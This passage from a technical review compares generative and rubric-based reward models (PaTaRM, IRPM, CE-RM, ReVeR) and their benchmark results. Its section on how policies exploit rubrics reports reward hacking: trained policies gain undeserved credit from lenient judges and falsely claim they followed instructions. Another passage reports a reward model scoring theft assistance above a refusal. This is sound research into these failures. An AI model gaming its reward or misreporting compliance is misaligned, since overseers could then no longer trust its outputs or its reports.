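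That benchmark, RABench, uses the other 50 principles. It contains 1,002 rankings that two people checked. RewardAnything's accuracy was close to GPT-4.1's 82.5%. The best scalar model scored lower, at 71.4%, as expected, because scalar models don't learn to follow a stated principle. GPT-4.1 was one of the four models that produced the benchmark's labels, and RewardAnything learned from labels by the same four, so both have an advantage over models with no connection to the labeling.

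On RM-Bench, RewardAnything used a principle that puts factual accuracy before style and length. It scored 84.4 on the hard pairs, ahead of the 32B RM-R1 model and ten points above its base model, Qwen3-8B. The principle is the same rule that the benchmark uses to label its pairs. The result shows that a one-sentence principle can correct a bias towards length, but the user has to know about the bias first.

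The wording of the principle greatly affected accuracy when Yu, Zeng and colleagues tried several on the hard pairs, and rules about which aim comes first worked best. Accuracy was 82.5% under a principle of considering only correctness, 81.6% when length could break ties, and much lower when length and correctness counted equally. A bare list of aims ("Good responses should be accurate and detailed") sometimes did worse than the nearly empty "Good responses are preferred", because the list gave no way to choose between an accurate answer and a detailed one.

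A principle can also omit something the user takes for granted. In one example, the principle specified gentle teasing, and the prompt was a request for the best strategy for stealing a PlayStation. RewardAnything scored a serious refusal 1 out of 5 and gave a 2 to an answer that listed tools for the theft, because that answer at least opened playfully. A joking answer that discouraged theft got a 5. If a policy produced only the first two answers, training on these scores would push it towards helping with theft.

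The model worked as a training reward when it was given a more careful principle. The team trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 safety prompts, using the single principle that it should refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives and avoid refusing harmless requests. The trained model refused slightly fewer harmless requests than before and explained its necessary refusals more constructively. GPT-4.1 also preferred its general answers to those of a policy trained with a Skywork scalar model.

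### Rubrics written from the task

Few users will write a careful principle for each of the thousands of prompts in a training run, so many teams have a language model write a rubric for each task. A common method is to show the model a good answer and a bad one and ask what separates them. Liu and Wang (2026) point out in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* that this can miss requirements that both answers violate. If a prompt sets a limit of 100 words and both answers exceed it, the rubric may omit the limit and then give a later answer no credit for keeping to it.

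Their reward model, ReVeR, has a 4B generator that reads only the prompt. It works out what the user wants and how an answer might fail, then writes two kinds of criteria. *Hard rules* are requirements that an acceptable answer must meet, and *principles* are qualities that an answer can have to a greater or lesser degree. A separate 4B judge scores one answer at a time, giving 0 or 1 for each hard rule and 0 to 100 for each principle. The total is

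score = number of hard rules met + (average principle score) / 101

The second part of the score is always below 1, so the principles affect the ranking only among answers that meet the same number of hard rules. An answer that meets three rules and averages 40 on the principles scores 3.40, while one that meets two rules and averages 100 scores 2.99.

The same rubric applies to every answer to a prompt, so an answer's score doesn't depend on which other answers are present, whereas it can with DeepSeek-GRM. Scores still aren't comparable across prompts, because an answer to a prompt with two hard rules can never reach 3, but this doesn't matter for GRPO.

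Preference labels were used only to filter the training data. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote each rubric from the prompt and judged the two answers of a preference pair separately, without being shown which one people preferred. Liu and Wang kept an example only if the preferred answer scored higher, which happened for 73% of about 41,000 pairs. Because the label was hidden, the model could not tailor its judgement to a known winner, as it could with hinted sampling.

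ReVeR averaged 68.1 over eleven sets of preference pairs after this training, and 69.1 after reinforcement learning on the generator. The best competing 8B model was Rubric-ARM, which derives its criteria by contrasting answers, with an average of 66.3. CE-RM and PaTaRM, which the next section describes, averaged 64.0 and 58.0. ReVeR's lead comes mostly from the four sets that test instruction following. On ordinary chat pairs from RewardBench it scored 85.4, well below the 95.3 of the 32B RM-R1 model.

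As a side effect, the reinforcement learning made the generator write fewer hard rules. The generator earned a reward when its rubric led the judge to score the preferred answer higher, but nothing for a tie, and hard rules often produce ties. The share of hard rules fell from 66% to 53% on instruction-following prompts. In some rubrics, generic qualities such as accuracy replaced explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. Agreement with rubrics written by human experts, on a measure that combines coverage and precision, fell from 46.3 to 38.1. A generator that never sees the answers can thus acquire the same bias towards criteria that separate them, because the training reward also introduces it.

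### Judges that check with programs

A good rubric doesn't help if the judge misapplies it. In one of Liu and Wang's examples, a user asked which college to choose and wanted the letter p to appear at least 15 times in the reply. One answer contained 16 and the other 13. ReVeR and Rubric-ARM generated almost the same hard rule, but Rubric-ARM's judge, which can only read, preferred the answer with 13 in all six runs. ReVeR's judge, which can run Python code, counted the letters and chose correctly every time.

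The tool-augmented judge chooses which criteria to check with a program. Programs can check counts, forbidden words, formats and arithmetic, but the judge still has to read the answer to assess its relevance and reasoning. In the training data, the judge ran code in 59% of cases. When it selected from 16 answers by another model, average accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, rose by 9.8 points to 85.1. A perfect selector would have achieved about one and a half times that improvement.

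Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, applied a stricter division to questions about images. The rubric specifies how to check each criterion. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as the time on a clock, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a fixed program compares it with the correct one. A language model judges the other criteria and gives no, half or full credit for each.

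The team also restricted these models' inputs. The extractor doesn't get the correct value, since it might copy that value instead of finding the one in the answer. Neither the extractor nor the judge gets the image, because a model that has it might solve the problem itself and credit an answer that never stated the solution. To test these precautions, the team measured how many of 1,000 deliberately defective answers the scoring model wrongly credited.

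| Setting | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Undeserved credit: no final answer | Undeserved credit: plausible but wrong | Undeserved credit: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All precautions | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Correct values visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No checking program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, so a standard test would not have shown the difference. The difference matters in reinforcement learning because the policy produces more of whatever earns undeserved credit. Even with all precautions, 18% of adversarial checks resulted in undeserved credit.

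The method also keeps good scores on minor criteria from making up for a serious failure. The rubric marks each criterion as essential or additional, and an answer gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. A text with one copying error and a text with ten can both score above 0.9, so the program stretches the scores within each group of answers before adding up the criteria. If no answer in a group exceeds a threshold, the group's stretched scores can't rise above 0.5. This cap preserves some information about how good the answers are in absolute terms, which a purely relative score would lose.

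The team trained a 30B vision-language model separately on three datasets, once with rubrics and once with rewards for correct final answers alone. Before this training, the model averaged 73.5 over 15 benchmarks. Answer rewards alone raised the average to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 on the three datasets, while training with rubrics raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. For every run, the team reported the checkpoint that scored best on those same benchmarks. The gains from rubrics are consistent but small, and most of the improvement over the original model came from checking final answers.

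### How policies exploit a rubric

A policy can earn undeserved credit when the judge misapplies the rubric or when the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They used three leading models to check the results.

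To measure judging errors, the team examined criteria that the training judge credited for the first time at each checkpoint. With the weak judge in medicine, all three checking models rejected 39% of these newly credited criteria early in training and 65% at the end. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited a claim that the answer merely implied, or accepted the right topic in place of the specific point.

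A policy can also claim that it followed the instructions when it didn't. Liu and Wang trained a policy with Rubric-ARM's judge and tested it on the 541 prompts of IFEval. It ended 133 answers with a summary or self-assessment, and in 56 of those it explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions. The untrained policy made such a claim once. After training, the share of prompts on which the policy followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Policies trained with ReVeR made at most two such claims, probably because claiming compliance doesn't change a word count.

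A stronger judge doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's. The models chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

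This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. After training, the policy met more of the first kind of criterion (42.5% by weight, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the second. Its answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, because the team did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics. The evaluators were also language models rather than doctors.

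Generic criteria are another weak point because they recur across prompts. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary and so counts as "well-organized" on every prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as judge, then graded its answers to new medical questions with both that judge and a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

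As a remedy, Yang and colleagues leave a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each training step. The reward scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. Late in training, leaving out half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 on science questions. The method slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On science questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the method. Duplicate criteria make random removal less effective. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a group, which improved the results further.

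Other methods change the rubric's content. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors, while trying to preserve what the original rubric required. This brings back criteria shaped by the answers, which Liu and Wang set out to avoid, but there is good reason to do so because a rubric written from the task alone can't cover every shortcut that a policy will find.

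## Training a model to score single answers from comparison data

A rubric lists what a judge should look for in an answer, but the judge must also learn whether the answer deserves a 6 or an 8. It could learn this directly from human ratings, but they are much scarcer than preference pairs. Policy training still needs a reward for every answer. According to *IRPM*, a judge that only compares answers can need nearly 5,000 comparisons to evaluate 100 of them.

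A scalar reward model can learn to score single answers from comparison data because the Bradley-Terry loss, though computed on pairs, adjusts each answer's score directly. A generative reward model instead writes its score as a number at the end of a critique, and training can't directly shift that number from 6 to 7. Reinforcement learning can only make whole critiques more or less likely, so each critique needs its own reward. A preference label specifies which of two answers should score higher, but not what either score should be.

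### Splitting a pair into two inputs

DeepSeek-GRM learned to score from labels that mark the best answer, but it reads all the answers together. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a judge that reads one answer at a time. They split each of their 22,000 synthetic preference pairs into two inputs, and the judge wrote its reasoning and a score from 0 to 10 for each. Both outputs received a reward of 1 if the preferred answer got the higher score, and 0 otherwise.

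The 8B pointwise judge gave the better answer a strictly higher score in 57.7% of JudgeBench pairs and 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs. The best pairwise 8B judge was right in both answer orders in 45.4% and 43.9% of pairs, respectively. Most of this gap comes from the measure, which penalises a pairwise judge whenever its verdict changes with the order. If the pointwise judge gets half credit for ties, which made up 9.4% of PPE Correctness pairs, its accuracy there is 58.5%, close to the 58% to 59% that the pairwise judges scored in a single order.

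The reward for each critique also depends on one other critique. Suppose the judge fairly gives the chosen answer a 7 but overrates the rejected answer with an 8. Both critiques earn nothing, although only the second was wrong. Writing several critiques of each answer makes it possible to separate the good ones from the bad.

### PaTaRM

Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, compare each critique's score with the average score of the other answer. For one preference pair, training works as follows:

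1. **Critiques.** The model writes several critiques of the chosen answer and, separately, several of the rejected one. Each ends with a score out of 10. The model never sees the two answers together.
2. **Averages.** A program averages the scores for each answer.
3. **Rewards.** A critique of the chosen answer earns a reward if its score is above the rejected answer's average. A critique of the rejected answer earns one if its score is below the chosen answer's average.
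4. **Update.** GRPO makes the critiques with higher rewards more likely.

The reward is 1.2 for a margin of up to 2 points and 1.4 for a larger one. A critique on the wrong side gets 0, and there are deductions for bad formatting or an invalid score. With four critiques per answer, a pair might look like this:

| | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Critique 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
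| Chosen answer, score | 7 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Margin above 5.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | |
| Reward | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0 | |
| Rejected answer, score | 6 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Margin below 6.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | |
| Reward | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.4 | |

Standardising the chosen answer's four rewards gives advantages of about +0.45, +0.81, +0.45 and −1.71. Training therefore mainly discourages the critique that scored the chosen answer 5. The third critique gets a positive advantage even though one critique of the rejected answer gave a higher score, because averaging reduces the effect of any single score.

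The rule can still withhold reward from an accurate critique. If both answers are excellent and people slightly preferred one, a critique that gives the other a 9 may be fair, but it gets no reward unless the preferred answer's scores average more than 9.

Each PaTaRM critique applies two kinds of criteria. Some are fixed for the type of task: usefulness for chat, correctness and logic for mathematics and code, and safety for risky requests. These come with descriptions of what the score levels mean. The model then adds one to three criteria of its own after reading the answer, so two answers to the same request can be scored on different criteria. In one case, a user wanted a very easy way to clean a showerhead. The chosen answer suggested soaking it in vinegar, and PaTaRM gave that answer 9 for usefulness, 8 for simplicity and 7 for safety, with an overall score of 8.3. The rejected answer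 suggested a brush and scored 4.8 overall. For that answer, the model added a fourth criterion, comprehensiveness, and gave it only 4.

Jian and colleagues built PaTaRM from Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, drawing training data from 73,381 public preference pairs. For reinforcement learning, they kept 20,853 pairs that a 32B model had judged correctly in one to six of eight attempts. A 72B model wrote critiques with scores for the remaining pairs, and the team kept 17,817 where the chosen answer scored more than 2 points above the rejected one. PaTaRM first learned to imitate these critiques. No person scored answers for this step, but the 72B model's scores gave PaTaRM an initial scale. The 8B model scored 78.3 on RewardBench after imitation alone and 84.3 after reinforcement learning.

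### Why the constant reward failed

Jian and colleagues also tried a constant reward of 1.3 for any margin above zero, but the 8B model's accuracy collapsed late in training. They attribute the collapse to giving the full reward for even the smallest lead, which meant training did not encourage the model to find differences that would justify a larger one. In their account, the model could rely on shortcuts, the margins shrank, and eventually small random variations in the scores were enough to reverse the order.

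Under GRPO, the two-step reward also keeps favouring clear separation after the order is right. When all critiques of an answer are on the right side, a constant reward makes every advantage zero, whereas two-step rewards of 1.2, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.4 give advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1.

During training with the two-step reward, the 8B model's average margin on RewardBench grew from 3.2 to 4.6 points because the rejected answers' scores fell more than the chosen answers' scores. The average for rejected answers dropped from 4.5 to 2.0, and the average for chosen answers from 7.8 to 6.7. Jian and colleagues correctly present this as evidence that the model doesn't simply inflate its scores. It also means that a score of 5 meant something different at the end of training than at the beginning.

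### PaTaRM against a scalar model

To separate the method from the data, Jian and colleagues trained scalar Bradley-Terry models from the same Qwen3 models on the same pairs.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B before training | 78.1 | 71.0 | 62.8 |
| Scalar, 8B | 86.3 | 70.3 | 56.2 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3 | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3 14B before training | 81.9 | 73.2 | 64.9 |
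| Scalar, 14B | 89.9 | 70.9 | 56.2 |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2 | 80.3 | 73.0 |

The scalar models beat PaTaRM on RewardBench but clearly lost to it on RM-Bench, where they scored slightly below the untrained models. The 8B scalar model still led on RM-Bench's easy pairs, 84.6 to 82.8, so PaTaRM's advantage comes from pairs where style doesn't indicate the better answer. The comparison is fair with respect to preference labels, but PaTaRM also learned from a 72B model's critiques, which a scalar model can't use.

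Scoring answers in isolation also lowers accuracy. When the 8B PaTaRM model received both answers in one prompt, without further training, its accuracy rose to 87.0 on RewardBench and 81.9 on RM-Bench.

The team then used the matched models to pick the best of eight answers. With answers from GPT-4o-mini, the 8B models performed about equally well. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, both had a win rate of 59.9%, compared with 57.9% for a random pick. With answers from the weaker Qwen3-4B, the scalar model barely improved on a random pick (14.7% against 14.2%), while PaTaRM reached 20.0%. The 14B PaTaRM model beat its scalar counterpart in nine of ten comparisons across both sets of answers.

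Jian and colleagues also tested the effect of reversing 10% to 20% of the labels at random. PaTaRM's best RewardBench accuracy was higher than with clean labels, while the scalar model's was lower. The researchers suspect that a little noise keeps the model from settling on shortcuts too early. The benefit may not be specific to PaTaRM, because a pairwise generative model also finished slightly higher with 20% noise (87.2) than with none (86.5).

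With half the labels reversed, the scalar model and the pairwise generative model both fell to chance accuracy, while PaTaRM's accuracy dropped and then recovered. Labels reversed half the time carry no information about which answer is better, so PaTaRM can't have recovered by learning from them. Jian and colleagues think it kept some of the ability to rank answers that it had acquired by imitation. The result is therefore evidence that bad labels damage PaTaRM less than the other two models.

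### Training policies with PaTaRM

In the test of PaTaRM as a training reward, the 8B model supplied the reward for GRPO on prompts from real chat conversations. The table gives the average score on IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether models follow checkable instructions.

| Policy | Before training | Trained with a Skywork scalar model | Trained with PaTaRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1 | 46.7 | 49.2 |
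| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.5 | 76.4 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.5 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.9 |

PaTaRM produced the better policy each time, but the table doesn't show why. The Skywork model is an 8B model from 2024 with a Llama base and different training data, and the team did not train a policy with its own matched scalar model. PaTaRM also benefited from its fixed criteria, which for these prompts were whether the answer covers every instruction and respects every constraint. IFEval measures almost exactly the same things.

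On mathematics, PaTaRM did slightly better than a reward based on the final answer alone. A Qwen3-8B policy trained with PaTaRM scored 95.2% on MATH-500 and 94.3% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, compared with 95.0% and 90.6% when trained with the final-answer reward. These figures come from step 96 of training, so they don't show which reward works better in a longer run.

### IRPM

*IRPM*, which appeared three months after PaTaRM, uses a very similar reward but derives it from the Bradley-Terry model. A generative model can give the same answer different scores, so the score s is random. IRPM therefore defines the probability of preferring the chosen answer as an average over possible scores:

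P(chosen preferred) = E[σ(s_c − s_r)]

Here s_c is a score for the chosen answer, s_r is a score for the rejected one, and E is the expected value. The model writes G critiques of each answer, each with a score, and a program estimates the expected value by averaging σ(s_c − s_r) over all G × G pairs of scores. For the eight scores in the PaTaRM example, averaging over the 16 pairs gives a probability of 0.66.

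This average can be divided into a reward for each critique, namely its own average over the G critiques of the other answer. In the example, the critique that scored the chosen answer 8 gets 0.89 and the one that scored it 5 gets 0.40. The IRPM team tested this reward and four simpler ones on a 32B model:

- **Preference:** the exact reward just described.
- **Win rate:** the share of the other answer's scores that the critique's score is on the right side of.
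- **Mean:** +1 if the score is on the right side of the other answer's average, and −1 otherwise.
- **Median:** the same, with the median in place of the average.
- **Interval:** the same, but the score must also clear a confidence interval around the average.

The exact reward was the only one that failed. Training collapsed as the scores for the same answer spread further apart. The sigmoid keeps rising slightly even when the score gap is large, and GRPO magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose two critiques score the chosen answer 9 and 9.5, and all critiques of the rejected answer give 3. The rewards are 0.9975 and 0.9985. Both critiques place the chosen answer well above the rejected one, but if they are the only two in the group, their advantages are −1 and +1. The model therefore keeps learning to prefer more extreme scores long after it ranks the answers correctly.

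The mean version, which simplifies the objective that the theory supports, worked best. It closely resembles PaTaRM's reward and differs mainly in how it accounts for the strength of a preference. PaTaRM gives a larger reward when the model's own scores are far apart, whereas IRPM requires a larger margin when people's preference was strong. For pairs that annotators marked "much better", a score must exceed the other answer's average by more than 1 point. In the example, the critiques that scored the chosen answer 7 and 8 would still receive +1, but the one that scored it 6 would receive −1.

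The PaTaRM and IRPM results on constant rewards conflict. GRPO's standardisation turns rewards of 1.3 and 0 into the same advantages as rewards of +1 and −1, so PaTaRM's failed constant reward and IRPM's best reward have almost the same effect. IRPM trained well with a constant reward even without the higher threshold for strong preferences, and at ten times PaTaRM's learning rate, so the constant reward can't be the whole cause of PaTaRM's collapse. One possible factor is that PaTaRM writes some criteria after reading the answer, which gives it more freedom to justify a score it reached by a shortcut.

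IRPM needs no imitation stage, and its template lists six fixed criteria instead of having the model write its own: instruction following, relevance, accuracy, completeness, clarity and safety. The template also describes five bands of scores from 0 to 10, with any harmful answer in the lowest. In one example, an answer to a physics question named the correct option, then multiplied where it should have divided and ended with a different option. IRPM's critique identified the mistake and the contradiction, and IRPM gave the answer a 2.

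The training data were about 21,000 human preference pairs from HelpSteer3, with four critiques per answer. Removing pairs where one answer was only slightly better raised an 8B model's average score on RM-Bench and JudgeBench from 70.7 to 72.9. The higher bar for strong preferences added another 1.1 points. Training the model to give scores without critiques lowered the average by 2.4 points, with most of the drop on JudgeBench.

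The team also trained other kinds of reward model from Qwen3 32B on the same pairs:

| 32B model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, scoring single answers | 76.8 | 68.9 |
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry | 74.3 | 68.9 |
| Generative, pairwise | 84.3 | 71.1 |
| IRPM | 79.6 | 74.6 |

As in the PaTaRM experiments, the scalar model scored below the untrained model on RM-Bench, and the pointwise generative model scored above it. The pairwise model had a small overall lead. In a separate test with 8B models and equal numbers of critiques, the pairwise model led at every budget, by 0.9 to 1.9 points, so judging an answer without seeing the alternative loses some accuracy.

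### Ties and coarse scores

Pointwise judges often give two answers the same score. The 32B IRPM model did so in 8.2% of test pairs. Averaging eight scores per answer cut this to 0.47% and raised the model's average over four benchmarks from 77.2 to 81.4. Ties had already received half credit, so breaking them explains at most 3.9 points of that gain. Averaging must also have corrected some wrong orderings.

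*RRC* (2026) found a related weakness after training a pointwise generative model on HelpSteer3 to output a quality label and using the label's probability as the reward. The probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the reward hardly distinguished between answers of similar quality. IRPM instead reads a number, which can be a decimal, from the text, but its ties suggest that it also makes too few distinctions.

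The IRPM team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on WebInstruct, a set of questions from many subjects, and compared several reward models. With IRPM, the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, a larger gain than with the 32B *Reward Reasoning Model* or a 27B Skywork scalar model. IRPM beat the 32B RM-R1 model only when it averaged four scores per answer, which raised accuracy to 56.6%. Multiple-choice questions have definite answers, so this experiment is weak evidence of how IRPM would work as a reward for writing or advice.

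Training IRPM took 82 hours, compared with 60 for RM-R1's method on the same hardware, but the policy training that followed took 47 hours instead of 108. A scalar model was still much faster, taking 21 hours to train and 38 for policy training.

### CE-RM

PaTaRM's showerhead example contains a problem that neither reward rule addresses. If a judge writes separate criteria for each answer, a low score may reflect stricter criteria rather than a worse answer. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the model write the criteria from the prompt alone and apply the same list to every answer.

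They first tested the idea on Qwen3-Max, a large language model, without any training.

| Criteria | RewardBench (2 answers per prompt) | RewardBench 2 (4 answers) | RM-Bench (6 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None requested | 90.0 | 76.7 | 79.8 |
| Written for each answer | 90.3 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| Written once from the prompt | 90.6 | 79.8 | 83.0 |

The advantage of shared criteria over separate ones grows from 0.3 to 1.5 points as the number of answers increases. Inconsistency among the separate criteria could explain this growth, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

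CE-RM is a 4B model that learns both to write criteria and to apply them. For each preference pair, reinforcement learning has two stages:

1. **Criteria.** The model reads the prompt and writes four alternative lists of criteria.
2. **Evaluations.** For each list, the model evaluates the chosen answer twice and the rejected answer twice, always one answer at a time. It gives each criterion a score from 0 to 5 and the answer an overall score from 0 to 10, in half points.

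This produces 4 lists and 16 evaluations. Suppose that under one list the chosen answer scores 7 and 6, and the rejected answer scores 6.5 and 5. The chosen answer wins three of the four comparisons, so the list earns 0.75. Each evaluation earns the fraction of its two comparisons in which the chosen answer scores higher, which is 1 for the 7, 0.5 for the 6, 0.5 for the 6.5 and 1 for the 5. This is the same rule as IRPM's win-rate version. GRPO then compares lists with lists, evaluations of the chosen answer with each other, and evaluations of the rejected answer with each other, because the model wrote each kind of text from a different input.

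A list of criteria earns no reward for a tie, so a requirement that both answers meet, or both violate, brings no reward. The same weakness led ReVeR's generator to write fewer hard rules.

Hu and colleagues trained the model on only about 5,700 preference pairs, selected from a public set of 80,000. They first kept the pairs that the untrained 4B model judged correctly at most 60% of the time, then sampled about 12,000 of these, balanced across task types. Qwen3-Max, a much larger model, wrote three lists of criteria for each pair and scored both answers three times under each list. The team kept a pair if, under at least one list, every score for the chosen answer was higher than every score for the rejected one. In an initial stage of training, the model learned to imitate Qwen3-Max's criteria and scores on about 2,200 of the most reliable examples.

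CE-RM averaged 77.4 over five benchmarks, and 80.2 with four evaluations per answer. The best pointwise competitor compared, an 8B model that can run code, averaged 73.8. The number of criteria lists used in training affected CE-RM's average, which was 77.4 with four lists and two evaluations per answer but 75.3 with three lists and three evaluations, although the second setup takes one more text in total.

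About three quarters of the gain from reinforcement learning came from applying criteria better, and one quarter came from writing better criteria. The model averaged 76.5 on three benchmarks after imitation and 81.1 after reinforcement learning. When the final model used criteria from the imitation stage, it still averaged 80.0.

Hu and colleagues' policy-training experiment is the most informative of the three teams' because it includes a direct control, a second reward model trained in a similar way but with the answer in view when it writes criteria. They used each reward model to train Qwen3-8B on 50,000 prompts drawn at random from a larger public dataset. They then tested the trained models on two versions of Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares answers to difficult user requests.

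| Reward model | Arena-Hard, first version | Second version, hard prompts | Second version, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger-1, 32B | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| Criteria written for each answer | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

Shared criteria gave a better policy on all three tests, by much more than the statistical uncertainty of about two points. On creative writing, the trained policy also did far better than the untrained Qwen3-14B, which scored 24.7. But Hu and colleagues didn't include a scalar reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether writing critiques was worth the extra computation.

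### Criteria, scale and comparability

The three methods differ less in how they turn a preference into rewards than in what surrounds that step.

| | PaTaRM | IRPM | CE-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen3, 8B and 14B | Qwen3, 8B to 32B | Qwen3, 4B |
| Source of criteria | fixed for the type of task, plus some written for each answer | six fixed criteria for all tasks | written from the prompt, shared by all answers |
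| Description of score levels | in the criteria | in the template | only that higher is better |
| Scores to imitate first | from a 72B model | none | from Qwen3-Max |
| Reward for a critique | 1.2 or 1.4 on the right side, otherwise 0 | +1 or −1 | share of the other answer's scores it beats |

CE-RM has the highest reported score on RewardBench, 89.0 with one evaluation per answer, against 85.7 for the 8B IRPM model and 84.3 for the 8B PaTaRM model. But its base model is a later release of Qwen3, which may explain part of the lead. The three models score within two points of each other on RM-Bench. CE-RM also did better than PaTaRM on the preference pairs that Liu and Wang used to test ReVeR.

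None of the three rewards fixes the level of the scores. If the model subtracted 3 points from every score in the PaTaRM example, the chosen answer would get 4, 5, 3 and 2 and the rejected answer 3, 2, 4 and 1, but every reward would stay the same. This is also true for IRPM and CE-RM. The rewards allow any shift that keeps the scores within the scale. Three other things hold the scores in place: the wording of the template or criteria, the scores that the model imitated at first, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. These can fail, as PaTaRM's falling average scores show.

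*IRPM* describes its scores as comparable across sets of answers. This is true for answers to the same prompt, because the model scores each answer without seeing the others, but not necessarily for answers to different prompts. CE-RM's criteria change from prompt to prompt, which may even make comparisons across prompts harder. An answer that scores 7 on demanding criteria can be better than one that scores 8 on easy criteria.

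In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much it matters that comparison data omits how good a prompt's answers are overall. They trained small scalar models on prompts with four rated answers each. One version learned the rating differences among each prompt's answers and also their average rating. A second learned only the differences, and a third learned the differences along with averages taken from the wrong prompts. Each model then scored all the answers to 1,123 new prompts, and a program kept the top 30% of the whole pool.

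With 1.7B models, the answers kept by the first version had an average human rating 0.12 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those kept by the version that learned only differences. However, the version that learned only differences was slightly better at ordering answers to the same prompt (76.1% accuracy against 75.3%), so choosing a model by that measure alone would have meant using the worse one for deciding which answers to keep.

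Reward models trained on pairs still carry some information about absolute quality, although their loss doesn't require it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took an 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model and subtracted from each score the model's average for other answers to the same prompt. This can't change any ranking within a prompt, but the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.33 points, so the raw scores had evidently reflected real differences between prompts. The rating also fell, but by less, with two Claude models that scored answers with a single digit. A language model may already be able to judge quality roughly because of its earlier training. PaTaRM, IRPM and CE-RM could all benefit from this, but none of the teams tested it.

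Scores that only roughly reflect an answer's absolute quality are not enough for a fixed cut-off. For five of six reward models, a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of a dataset kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% in a different dataset. This doesn't matter for GRPO, but it does for uses such as filtering training data. Hu and colleagues suggest setting the scale with a small number of reliable but expensive human ratings, while the model learns the order of answers from cheaper comparisons.

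## Models that score each answer and also rank the pair

A reward model trained on both human ratings and human preferences can learn how to score each answer and how to rank the answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model that NVIDIA trained this way to supply rewards for its open language model of the same name.

The reward model reads a conversation and two candidate answers and reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of both. It then writes three numbers: a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each answer and a ranking from 1 to 6 for the pair. A ranking of 1 means that the first answer is much better, 2 that it is better and 3 that it is slightly better. A ranking of 4 means that the second answer is slightly better, 5 that it is better and 6 that it is much better. There is no value for a tie.

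### The HelpSteer3 labels

This design needs ratings and preferences for the same answers, and HelpSteer3 supplies both. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected the dataset's 40,476 pairs. About 46% of them come from general requests, 22% from coding, 20% from conversations in languages other than English and 12% from science and mathematics. The prompts come from real chatbot conversations, and two different models from a pool of 17 answered each one.

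Three to five people judged each pair independently. Annotators for the science pairs needed a relevant degree, and those for the coding pairs needed experience as software engineers. Each annotator worked in two steps:

1. **Rating.** The annotator rated each answer from 1 to 5 on five attributes, including overall helpfulness. A written justification of the helpfulness rating could not mention the other answer.
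2. **Comparison.** The annotator chose the better answer and stated how much better it was. If the two seemed equal, the guidelines told the annotator to lean slightly towards the shorter one.

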